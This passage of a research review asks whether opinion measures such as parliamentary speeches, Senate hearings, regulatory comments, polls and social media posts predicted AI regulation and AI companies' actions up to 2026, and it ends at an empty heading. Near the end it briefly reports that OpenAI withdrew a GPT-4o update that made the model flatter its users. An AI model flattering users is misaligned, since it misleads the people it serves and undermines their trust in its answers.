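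- **Compensation**, such as unemployment insurance and basic income

Chueri and Törnberg did not tell the model the speaker's party or whether that party was in government. This reduced the risk that the model would label speeches based on the party's reputation, though it could sometimes guess the party from the text. They then compared the model's labels with those of two people.

| Test | Lead coder, 538 speeches | Second coder, 190 difficult speeches |
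|---|---|---|
| Relevance, accuracy | 97.8% | 85.8% |
| Relevance, kappa | 0.947 | 0.679 |
| Threat or opportunity, F1 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Response, F1 | 0.878 | 0.828 |

The second test deliberately included borderline cases, earlier disagreements and rare responses, so its scores should be lower than they would be for typical speeches. The frame scores in both tests cover only speeches that both the person and the model labelled relevant. They also pool all the labels in a task, so common ones count for more, and the overall score for responses could be high despite mistakes on compensation.

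These tests also don't show how many speeches the word lists missed. The model's recall on relevance was 95.7% against the lead coder's labels, but it only saw speeches that the word lists had selected. A legislator who complained about "the app that sacked my constituent" might not have used any of the search terms.

Parliament discussed AI more often, but it remained a small subject. Candidate AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches about AI and work grew from about 0.2% to 0.6% of all speeches.

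Most of the proposed responses favoured adopting AI. Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of them, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Chueri and Törnberg then used statistical models to compare seven party families while allowing for differences between countries, individual parties and years.

| Party family | How speakers presented AI's effect on work | Leading response |
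|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat than an opportunity | Enablement and regulation about equally |
| Social democratic | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | An opportunity in roughly 80–86% of speeches | Enablement and investment |

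Radical-right speakers sounded much like the mainstream right, stressing national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This is the most surprising of the parties' positions, because the jobs of radical-right voters might seem to give their parties a reason to campaign against AI. Earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for these parties.

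The study covers only speeches about work, so the 21.8% figure for regulation doesn't measure support for AI regulation in general. A speech calling for safety tests on powerful models would count only if it also discussed work. An exploratory analysis found that copyright and the protection of creative work and media made up the largest part of the regulation category (36.1%), while the management of workers by algorithms, platform work and human oversight together made up only 13.0%.

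Chueri and Törnberg suggest that public unease about AI may be growing faster than parties are developing positions in response. They do not call this a failure of representation, because surveys and speeches cover different countries, people and periods. A legislator's survey answers also show her preferences, which may differ from what she chooses to emphasize in speeches. She could tell a pollster that she supports AI regulation and then give every speech on investment because her party is promoting it.

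### Senate hearings

Hearings let researchers see how company leaders and legislators respond to each other. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read roughly 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She argues that technology companies promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, which made it harder for critics to argue for strong regulation.

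Leach claims that senators repeated the AI industry's promises with less caution than the industry had shown. In her best example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that could help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

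The evidence that senators learned the idea of inevitability from companies is weaker. Leach quotes NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", alongside a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony. Both may have heard it elsewhere. A stronger test would compare how senators talked about AI before and after they met company leaders.

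Leach also argues, too strongly, that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit companies' power. Altman suggested at the first hearing that a new agency should license the most powerful systems, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers. Licensing might have protected established companies from competitors, but it would also have given the government power to stop a project.

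The study's account of who testified should also be read with caution. Leach refers to 21 witnesses in her methods and 16 in her findings, ten of them from industry. Her appendix labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as both academic and industry witnesses, although they are known for public warnings about AI. Counting them as industry witnesses would make the hearings look more one-sided than they were.

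Automated coding could extend this kind of analysis to many more hearings. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, assembled records of 32,697 congressional hearings from 1997 to January 2024 and used part of the collection to track a committee's stance on fossil fuels. But official transcripts can take months or years to appear, so they are poorly suited to a monthly measure of opinion. Politicians also now use hearings to persuade people who aren't in the room, as Hiray and colleagues point out, so a hostile question to a chief executive may be aimed at people watching the news.

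### Evidence in comments to regulators

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it usually has to invite written comments and consider them. These comments are more detailed than most speeches, and organisations write them to influence a decision. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information related to AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing most short submissions, mass campaigns and supplementary material.

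The researchers used a language model to extract citations, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86 against hand labels. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations of various kinds, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of it. These findings are evidence against a simple theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature.

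Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and the small number of sources they cite. This is suggestive, but citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A company could describe its own safety tests in detail without citing anything, while a campaign group could cite 50 weak articles. Businesses may also leave some of the citing to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The study can't show whether a particular company contradicted its public position, because it groups AI developers with other businesses and doesn't record whether each comment supported or opposed a rule.

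### Economists on an anonymous forum

People may speak more freely when they are anonymous. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, analysed about 1.26 million replies from 2012 to 2024 on Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum known for professional gossip and abuse. They used the titles and abstracts of 53,585 economics and business papers to define 32 research topics, including AI, and an embedding model to measure how close each reply was in meaning to each topic. A separate language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for openness, curiosity, negative tone and "poisonousness".

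Replies closer to the AI topic were less open and less curious, but also less toxic. The overall association was small. A reply one standard deviation closer to the AI topic scored at most about 0.01 lower on openness. AI-related discussion became less open in the years after 2012, began to recover around 2018 and was relatively favourable from 2022 onward.

Wang and Ge warn that their results are "not estimates of attitudes in the broader population of economists", because the forum isn't representative. Nobody can verify that its users are economists. Yet they write in their abstract that economists "have become increasingly open and curious". The data support only the claim that AI-related replies on the forum changed.

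Like other measures of tone, the scores measure how people write, not their stance on AI. For example, a reply that welcomes a thoughtful argument for banning AI from economics exams counts as open. Anonymity removes the fear of professional consequences, but it also makes it easier to provoke people for fun. People posting on a forum may therefore be performing as much as people giving speeches, though for a different audience.

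### When speech is strategic

Elites often have more to gain or lose from their public statements than ordinary people do. A minister may praise AI because the government has just funded a data centre, and a chief executive may call for regulation to reassure legislators or burden competitors. If they would say these things whatever they believed, their statements are poor evidence of their attitudes.

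The parliamentary data are weak evidence of this. After allowing for party family, country and year, governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour enablement. Governments have to defend their economic record, and opposition parties benefit from pointing out problems. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of taking office, and people in government may also change their minds as they learn more.

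In Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials, Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more about policy. In the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied, parties differed sharply even over whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. Politicians may hold similar expectations in private but mention in public only the ones that support their party's policies. However, the two studies cover different politicians, countries and years. A proper test would survey legislators confidentially and compare each one's answers with their speeches.

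A company's lobbying can also suggest different views from its public statements. Altman called for licences in May 2023. The following month, *Time* reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because Altman wanted licences only for systems above some level of capability. But an analyst who coded his testimony would have classed OpenAI as a supporter of regulation, while one who coded its lobbying papers might have classed it as an opponent.

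To make such comparisons fair, researchers need to code each document for its stance on the same proposition, such as "developers should need a licence to train the most powerful models". A broad label such as "supports regulation" hides the difference between backing a future agency and opposing a law that would take effect next year. Researchers should also record each document's date and intended audience, since a company can change its position between a hearing and a filing.

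Confidential surveys can reveal doubts that official company statements leave out. In a Pew survey, for example, 39% of private-sector experts reported a lack of confidence in companies, though most of these experts were not company leaders and many may have worked outside AI development. Surveying the leaders themselves would be harder because so few people run the most advanced AI companies that it would be difficult to publish their answers without revealing who gave them.

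One reply is that public positions matter whether or not they are sincere. Voters can hold a party to its promise to restrict AI even if its leader privately loves the technology. A company's written comment becomes part of the official record that an agency must consider. A party's declared position may also be more useful than its leader's private beliefs for predicting which coalition might support a bill.

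This argument is strongest when abandoning a public statement would hurt whoever made it. A party that votes against its own manifesto can lose supporters, and a company that publishes a precise safety commitment makes it easy for outsiders to notice a breach. The argument is weaker for general endorsements, because a company can support "sensible regulation" indefinitely while opposing every bill. A regulator may also respond formally to public comments without changing its rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text.

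Chueri and Törnberg's measure is therefore good evidence of the positions parties take in parliament, but much weaker evidence of what their members believe. The difference matters most when circumstances change. A legislator who praises AI only because her party is in government may stop if it loses the next election, while one who believes what she says probably won't.

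## Whether these measures have predicted regulation

A measure has predictive validity for regulation only if it is taken before a decision and forecasts the decision's direction or date better than a simple baseline, such as the guess that the law will stay as it is. That baseline is hard to beat because most proposals fail. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* (2026) reports that American states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, so a forecast that every bill would fail would have been right 88% of the time.

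### How to test a prediction

With many observations, such as yearly counts of AI bills in every state, researchers can use a lead-lag regression:

policyₜ = a + b × policyₜ₋₁ + c × opinionₜ₋₁ + errorₜ.

Policy activity in one period can be modeled as a constant a, plus b times activity in the previous period, plus c times earlier opinion, plus an error term for everything else. The baseline model omits opinion. Suppose a legislature introduced 50 AI bills last year, a is 10 and b is 0.9. The baseline forecast for this year is then 55 bills. Suppose also that opinion is measured as the number of points by which support for regulation exceeds its long-run average, and that c is 0.5. If support was 8 points above average, the forecast rises to 59. If legislators then introduce 60 bills, including opinion has reduced the error from five bills to one. One good year is weak evidence, so the researcher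 should check whether opinion reduces the errors over many periods that were not used to estimate a, b and c.

A positive c doesn't show that opinion caused the policy. A governor who plans to sign a bill may spend months praising it, and support may rise as a result. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) studies influence in this direction. To check for reverse causation, researchers can add future opinion to the regression. Next month's opinion can't cause this month's bills, so if it seems to predict them, the regression is picking up something other than the effect of opinion on policy. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) used this check in a study of whether media attention to the Epstein case led Donald Trump to post about new subjects. The coefficients on future attention added up to -0.042, statistically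 indistinguishable from zero.

This check can miss a shared cause, such as a frightening AI incident that changes poll answers within a week and leads to a bill three months later.

The hardest problem in testing whether these measures predict AI regulation is that there have been few decisions to test them on. Only 26 of the 136 state AI laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies, and these were not all independent decisions because some states copy others. Distinguishing a measure that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss takes about 37 independent decisions (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level). With only six decisions, a measure would have to predict all of them correctly to pass the same test, because a coin toss would get at least five right 11% of the time.

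### What research on other issues has found

Research on other issues gives some reason to expect public opinion to affect policy. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often after large shifts in opinion. But policy didn't change in about a third of all cases.

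In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. After they controlled for the other two groups, average citizens' preferences had almost no association with which changes were adopted. Critics reply that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things (the correlation in the study was 0.78), which makes their influence hard to separate. A less disputed finding, and a more useful one for forecasting AI policy, is that proposals favoured by 80% of the public were adopted only about 43% of the time. With no other information, a forecaster should therefore expect an AI law with 80% support not to pass.

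Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018) is more encouraging. Using data on American states from 1936 to 2014, they found that more liberal publics later got more liberal policies. The effect in any one year was small, but it added up to large changes over many years. Changes in party control accounted for only part of it, so politicians who stayed in office must also have adapted. But they measured broad liberalism over eight decades, and a state could respond to its public in general while ignoring it on AI.

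The thermostat model, which Wlezien set out in 1995, explains why the relationship can also run backwards. It defines the demand for more regulation as the difference between the policy people want and the policy they have:

demand = preferred policy − current policy.

If people want regulation at level 8 and have it at level 3, their demand for more is 5. A law that raises regulation to level 5 cuts that demand to 3, even though people still want level 8. Fewer people would then tell a pollster that they want more regulation, and an analyst might conclude that the public had turned against regulation when the law had only met part of the demand.

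Americans' demand for AI regulation has shown no such fall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% of respondents in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin asked a similar question in October, and the figure was 76%, even though states had passed new laws and the federal government had acted in the meantime. The surveys used different samples, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The new rules may have been too small or too obscure for most people to notice, or people may have wanted more regulation as AI became more powerful.

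### The one direct test on AI

Only one published study appears to test statistically whether public attention to AI comes before policymakers' attention to it. None appears to test whether opinion on AI forecasts laws better than a baseline. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and international competition.

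In weeks when public tweets were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI, an increase of 22.4% over their weekly average. When congressional tweets were one standard deviation higher, public tweets rose by only 2.4%. These figures compare the two groups within the same week, so they can't show which came first. A second model predicted each week from the previous two and allowed all three groups to affect one another. In this model, public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention, while Congress had no clear effect on the public.

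Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress when it discussed AI in general or its economic side, but not when it discussed ethics. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The increase was 20.2% for innovation, which was statistically significant, and 13.1% for ethics, which was not. The published p-values imply that the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error, so the data are compatible with equal influence.

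People who use the hashtag #AI are also a questionable stand-in for the public, as Schiff recognises, since many of them probably work in or follow the industry. The study's outcome is tweets, and a senator can tweet about AI every day without voting on a single bill. Outside AI, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) includes a study that used tweets about state governors to help explain their COVID-19 policies, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI laws.

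Other studies explain AI legislation without measuring opinion on AI. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 state bills and found that younger, richer and more Democratic states introduced the most, while states with Republican voters or older, poorer populations introduced few. Its method looks for combinations of conditions that go with high or low activity, which describes past patterns well but doesn't test forecasts. The Institute for Family Studies cites 1,136 bills for 2025 alone, about three times as many, so the number to forecast depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill.

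In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied state AI legislation from 2018 to 2022. They found that states were more likely to adopt AI policies under Democratic control and less likely to when unemployment or inflation rose. Because prices rose nationwide at the end of this short period, the inflation result may reflect something else that was different about those years.

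Opinion on AI can't easily explain these differences between states, because it hardly varies by region. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, the share saying government does too little ranged from 73% in the South to 80% in the West. Legislative activity varied far more, and Denford and colleagues placed nearly the whole South in their low group for bills that protect individuals.

### Six decisions

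There are too few laws for a good regression, so the next best test is to score forecasts of individual decisions. The table covers six prominent ones since 2024. The poll-based forecast is that governments will do what most people want, which in all six cases meant keeping or tightening controls on AI. The baseline forecast is that the law will stay as it was, with any start dates already in it unchanged.

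| Decision | Forecast from polls | Baseline forecast | Outcome | Rival explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor signs | No new law | Veto | Lobbying |
| US Senate vote on a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | No ban | No ban | No ban | States defending their powers |
| Safety laws in California and New York, late 2025 | Governors sign | No new laws | Both signed | Milder bills with less industry opposition |
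| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems, November 2025 | Duties start on time | Duties start on time | Commission proposes delay | Lobbying and late technical standards |
| UK bill on the most powerful AI, 2025 | Government introduces bill | No new law | Postponed | Relations with the US and investors |
| US federal action on frontier models, June 2026 | Tighter control | No new controls | Tighter control | Security |

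Each forecast is right three times out of six. The baseline would do slightly worse if it used Governor Gavin Newsom's veto record to predict his decision on SB 1047. He had vetoed only about 15% of the bills that reached him in 2023, so the baseline would have predicted that he would sign. Scoring past decisions is also easier than forecasting, because anyone who writes the rules afterwards already knows the outcomes.

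Even in the poll that AIPI worded jointly with a critic of SB 1047, 62% of likely voters supported the bill. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it by wide margins. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill. Democrats ran both the legislature and the governor's office, so party control can't explain the veto. Lobbying and concern for an important local industry fit better, though Newsom may simply have found the objections convincing.

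**The ban on state laws.** In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A poll that spring by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the moratorium, found that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Senate's vote matched the polls, but the House had voted the other way six weeks earlier, when public opinion was similar. The change came after Republican governors, attorneys general of both parties and child-safety groups campaigned against the moratorium and an attempted compromise in the Senate collapsed. The 99–1 vote also overstates opposition in the Senate, because even the moratorium's main sponsor voted to remove it once it was going to lose.

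**Later state laws.** A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Pew's measure of national concern moved only from 51% to 50% between the two decisions, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain why Newsom signed the second bill. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, another safety law for powerful models, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

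Colorado, by contrast, postponed its 2024 law against harms such as algorithmic discrimination in the same period. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, describes fierce lobbying by industry and consumer groups during a special session in August 2025. Legislators couldn't agree on how to amend the law and delayed it until June 2026.

**The EU's delay.** The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to apply most of its requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving that date to December 2027 or later. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans had said AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. By contrast, Ipsos had found that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI had risen in both Germany and France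 since 2022, which might have suggested less pressure for strict rules. Neither survey included a question about the start date. European companies had lobbied for a pause, and the technical standards needed for compliance were late.

**The UK's delayed bill.** Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. By early 2025, a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes had found that 72% of the British public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the bill by at least a year. Of the six cases, this is the clearest failure of public opinion to predict regulation, because the government retreated from regulation even as support for it grew. Ministers wanted to attract AI investment and avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration,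 and they also had to settle a dispute over copyright.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a sharp turn in federal policy in June 2026. An executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their top models before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Polls predicted the direction of these actions, but only loosely, because export controls are a national security tool and very different from the independent safety standards that most people tell pollsters they want.

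News coverage would have predicted the six decisions no better than polls. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage of AI and its dangers had grown by mid-2023, before any of the decisions. A forecaster who took that growth as a sign of coming regulation would have made the same prediction each time as one who relied on polls.

### Steady support and changing decisions

Support for regulation stayed high throughout these cases, while decisions went in both directions. If 65% of people wanted more regulation before both a veto and a signature, that level of support can't explain why the outcomes differed. Better polling can't solve this problem, because a variable that never moves away from its average contributes nothing to the lead-lag regression, whatever the value of c.

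In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought to override state AI laws. Six months later, his administration forced a company to withdraw its models. Public opinion doesn't explain this change. Navigator Research put support for more regulation at 60% at the time of the first action, and Annenberg's spring survey found broadly similar support before the second. Party control doesn't explain it either, since the same party held the White House and Congress both times. Security concerns are a better explanation because they could have changed with new information about what the models could do.

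One reply is that steady support works slowly, as Caughey and Warshaw found for other policies. The growth of state legislation fits this. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) notes that states had enacted one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. But AI spread enormously over those years, and legislatures might have passed more laws even if the public had been indifferent. Another reply is that majority support may limit what politicians can do in public. It probably helped make the moratorium hard to defend in an open vote, although it didn't stop the president from pursuing a similar aim by executive order. Both replies concern the general direction of policy and don't explain its timing.

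### Salience, intensity and elite framing

Salience is a more promising predictor than support because it changes more. In Navigator Research's polls, support for more regulation rose by only six points between December 2025 and October 2026, while the share naming AI as a top priority tripled. When few people are paying attention, organised interests can shape laws more easily, and politicians risk little by ignoring the majority.

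So far, however, the timing of regulation doesn't match the rise in salience well. Salience was only 7% in the month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. It was 11% in August 2026, two months after the federal government acted on frontier models, and most of the rise came later. Low salience may help explain why the successful state bills were ones that much of the industry could accept, but this explanation is after the fact. The surge in autumn 2026 is too recent to test against national legislation.

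Intensity, or how strongly people hold a view, should matter for similar reasons. A thousand people who would change their vote over AI may worry a legislator more than ten thousand who mildly favour a bill. Few surveys measure intensity well. Nearly half of AIPI's respondents had said that a representative's support for SB 1047 wouldn't affect their vote, which suggests Newsom had little to fear from a veto. Unless surveys ask the same question before other decisions, nobody can tell whether intensity predicts them.

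Legislators and officials, unlike the public, decide whether to regulate AI, but the tone of their reports may predict regulation less well than whether a state has an AI committee at all. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports stressed benefits more than risks. If that emphasis predicted policy well, these states should have been reluctant to regulate. But they also cite Parinandi and colleagues' finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. However, a state that already plans to legislate is also more likely to set up a committee.

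An experiment casts further doubt on the importance of frames. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, contacted state legislators about AI policy and measured whether they clicked on links or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, but ethical and economic framings were equally effective. Clicking a link is very different from voting for a bill, but the experiment gives no sign that knowing the frame would improve a forecast of regulation.

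Party positions are probably the most useful elite measure. In Parinandi and colleagues' data, state legislative votes on AI were not especially partisan at first, but by 2022 they were more partisan than the average vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) also traces a shift from apparent bipartisanship to division. However, the state legislative result comes from only 32 votes on bills, and the 2026 turn in federal policy shows that party control doesn't fully determine regulation.

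### The 2026 midterms

Polls predicted regulation best in the elections of 3 November 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, of which the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have favoured it. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Opponents of development then won all 21 contests in Ohio.

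But a forecaster who knew only that voters had favoured limits in all six local measures decided before November would have done just as well, getting 40 of 41 right. The contests also weren't independent, since four were rezoning proposals in a single Ohio town. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, and all of the contests took place where someone had put the question on the ballot, which is more likely where a project has already angered people.

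The bigger difference from SB 1047 is that voters made these decisions themselves. Polls can forecast a vote on nearly the same question, but they do much worse when a governor, ministry or legislature decides. Many people also object to the electricity and water a local data centre would use, so opposing one does not necessarily mean supporting AI safety rules.

How much AI affected the choice of candidates is less clear. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. According to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both can be true, because a voter can count data centres as a major factor and the cost of living as the main one. In July, 29% of registered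 voters named an economic issue when Pew Research Center (2026) asked which single issue they most wanted candidates to discuss.

The exit polls also show why support for a policy may not turn into votes for it. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a data centre in their area, but mostly voted for Republican candidates. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which would have made it hard to choose on that basis. Before the election, Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favoured a federal agency to regulate AI. When voters on both sides agree, a candidate has less to gain from raising the subject unless the opponent publicly disagrees.

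Some politicians seem to have responded to public opinion before anyone voted. In Mills's account, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their private polling. If politicians change position before an election, an analyst who looks only at the results will underestimate the influence of opinion.

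The campaign was a poor test of whether the industry's money can defeat public opinion. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. One network, which wanted light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York. A rival network, which wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, probably more because of the national swing to the Democrats than because of AI. Election spending is also different from lobbying over the text of a bill, which seems to have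 mattered more in California and Colorado.

The midterm results do allow a better test. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took majorities in at least 11 more state legislative chambers, including the Texas House and both chambers in Arizona, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. If party control drives AI legislation, the number of AI bills in 2027 should rise most in the states that changed hands. If salience drives it, the number should also rise in states where control stayed the same but voters came to care more about AI. Researchers could publish both forecasts now, along with a baseline that repeats each state's 2026 total, and later see which is most accurate. They would need state-level polls on how much AI matters to voters, taken before the new sessions begin.

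## Whether these measures have predicted what AI companies do

A company can change a product in days without waiting for a vote, so opinion might affect AI companies sooner than it affects the law. Pressure could come from customers, staff or investors, or from executives' fear of regulation. The table shows which measures should detect each kind of pressure and how a company might respond.

| Source of pressure | Measures that should pick it up | Likely response |
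|---|---|---|
| Customers | Usage, cancellations, posts about a named product | Restoring a feature, changing a model's tone |
| Staff | Resignations, open letters, confidential staff surveys | Changing a contract, a release date or the safety budget |
| Investors | Share prices, demand for new shares, questions to executives | Disclosing more, spending less, moving a stock market listing |
| Fear of regulation | Salience in polls, bills, legislators' speeches | Voluntary safeguards, public commitments, lobbying |

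National surveys of attitudes to AI are mainly relevant to the last row. They include people who dislike AI but have never paid for it, and so cannot cancel a subscription. A few thousand devoted subscribers can worry a company even if they barely affect a poll's results.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT for most users. The chief executive, Sam Altman, held a question session on Reddit that quickly filled with complaints (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). That weekend he said subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He admitted in a post that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people (quoted in Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

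The link between opinion and conduct is unusually clear in this case because OpenAI described it. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it restored GPT-4o after some paying customers ("a subset of Plus and Pro users") said they wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It added that this feedback shaped the personality of two later models.

The protest on X was small. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. A national poll would have missed these people. The negative share of Reddit posts about OpenAI jumped after the switch, but that left only a few days to forecast the reversal.

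The same method would have failed six months later. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gathered 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, above its August level, but OpenAI still retired the model.

Usage was the better guide to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o. Roth reports in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* that Altman said in August that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models. In January, the company justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. On a service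 as large as ChatGPT, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, Altman had named the criterion in advance, and only OpenAI had the data.

Wu's corpus is more useful for learning why people objected. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model and 29% cited users' rights. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. The scarcity of such posts may help explain why the second protest had so little effect, although people who had already left would have had less reason to post.

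### Changes after scandals

Other products have changed within days of a public scandal. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users shared historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. Both companies acknowledged the faults users had complained about.

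In other cases, companies faced legal pressure as well as public anger. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and a week later the company said it would introduce parental controls. In mid-January 2026, X tightened its limits on image editing by the chatbot Grok, which users had used to make sexualised images of real women and children. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. A sentiment score would probably have fallen in both cases, but it couldn't show whether the companies were responding to the public, the courts or the regulators.

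These examples also exaggerate how well outrage predicts product changes, because people remember them partly for the changes that followed. A fair test would need a list of every surge of complaints, including those that companies ignored. Suppose companies reversed a decision within two weeks of 10 out of 50 surges, but in only 2% of ordinary two-week periods. A reversal would then be ten times as likely after a surge, but someone who predicted one after every surge would be wrong four times out of five. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for AI products.

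### The resignation of September 2026

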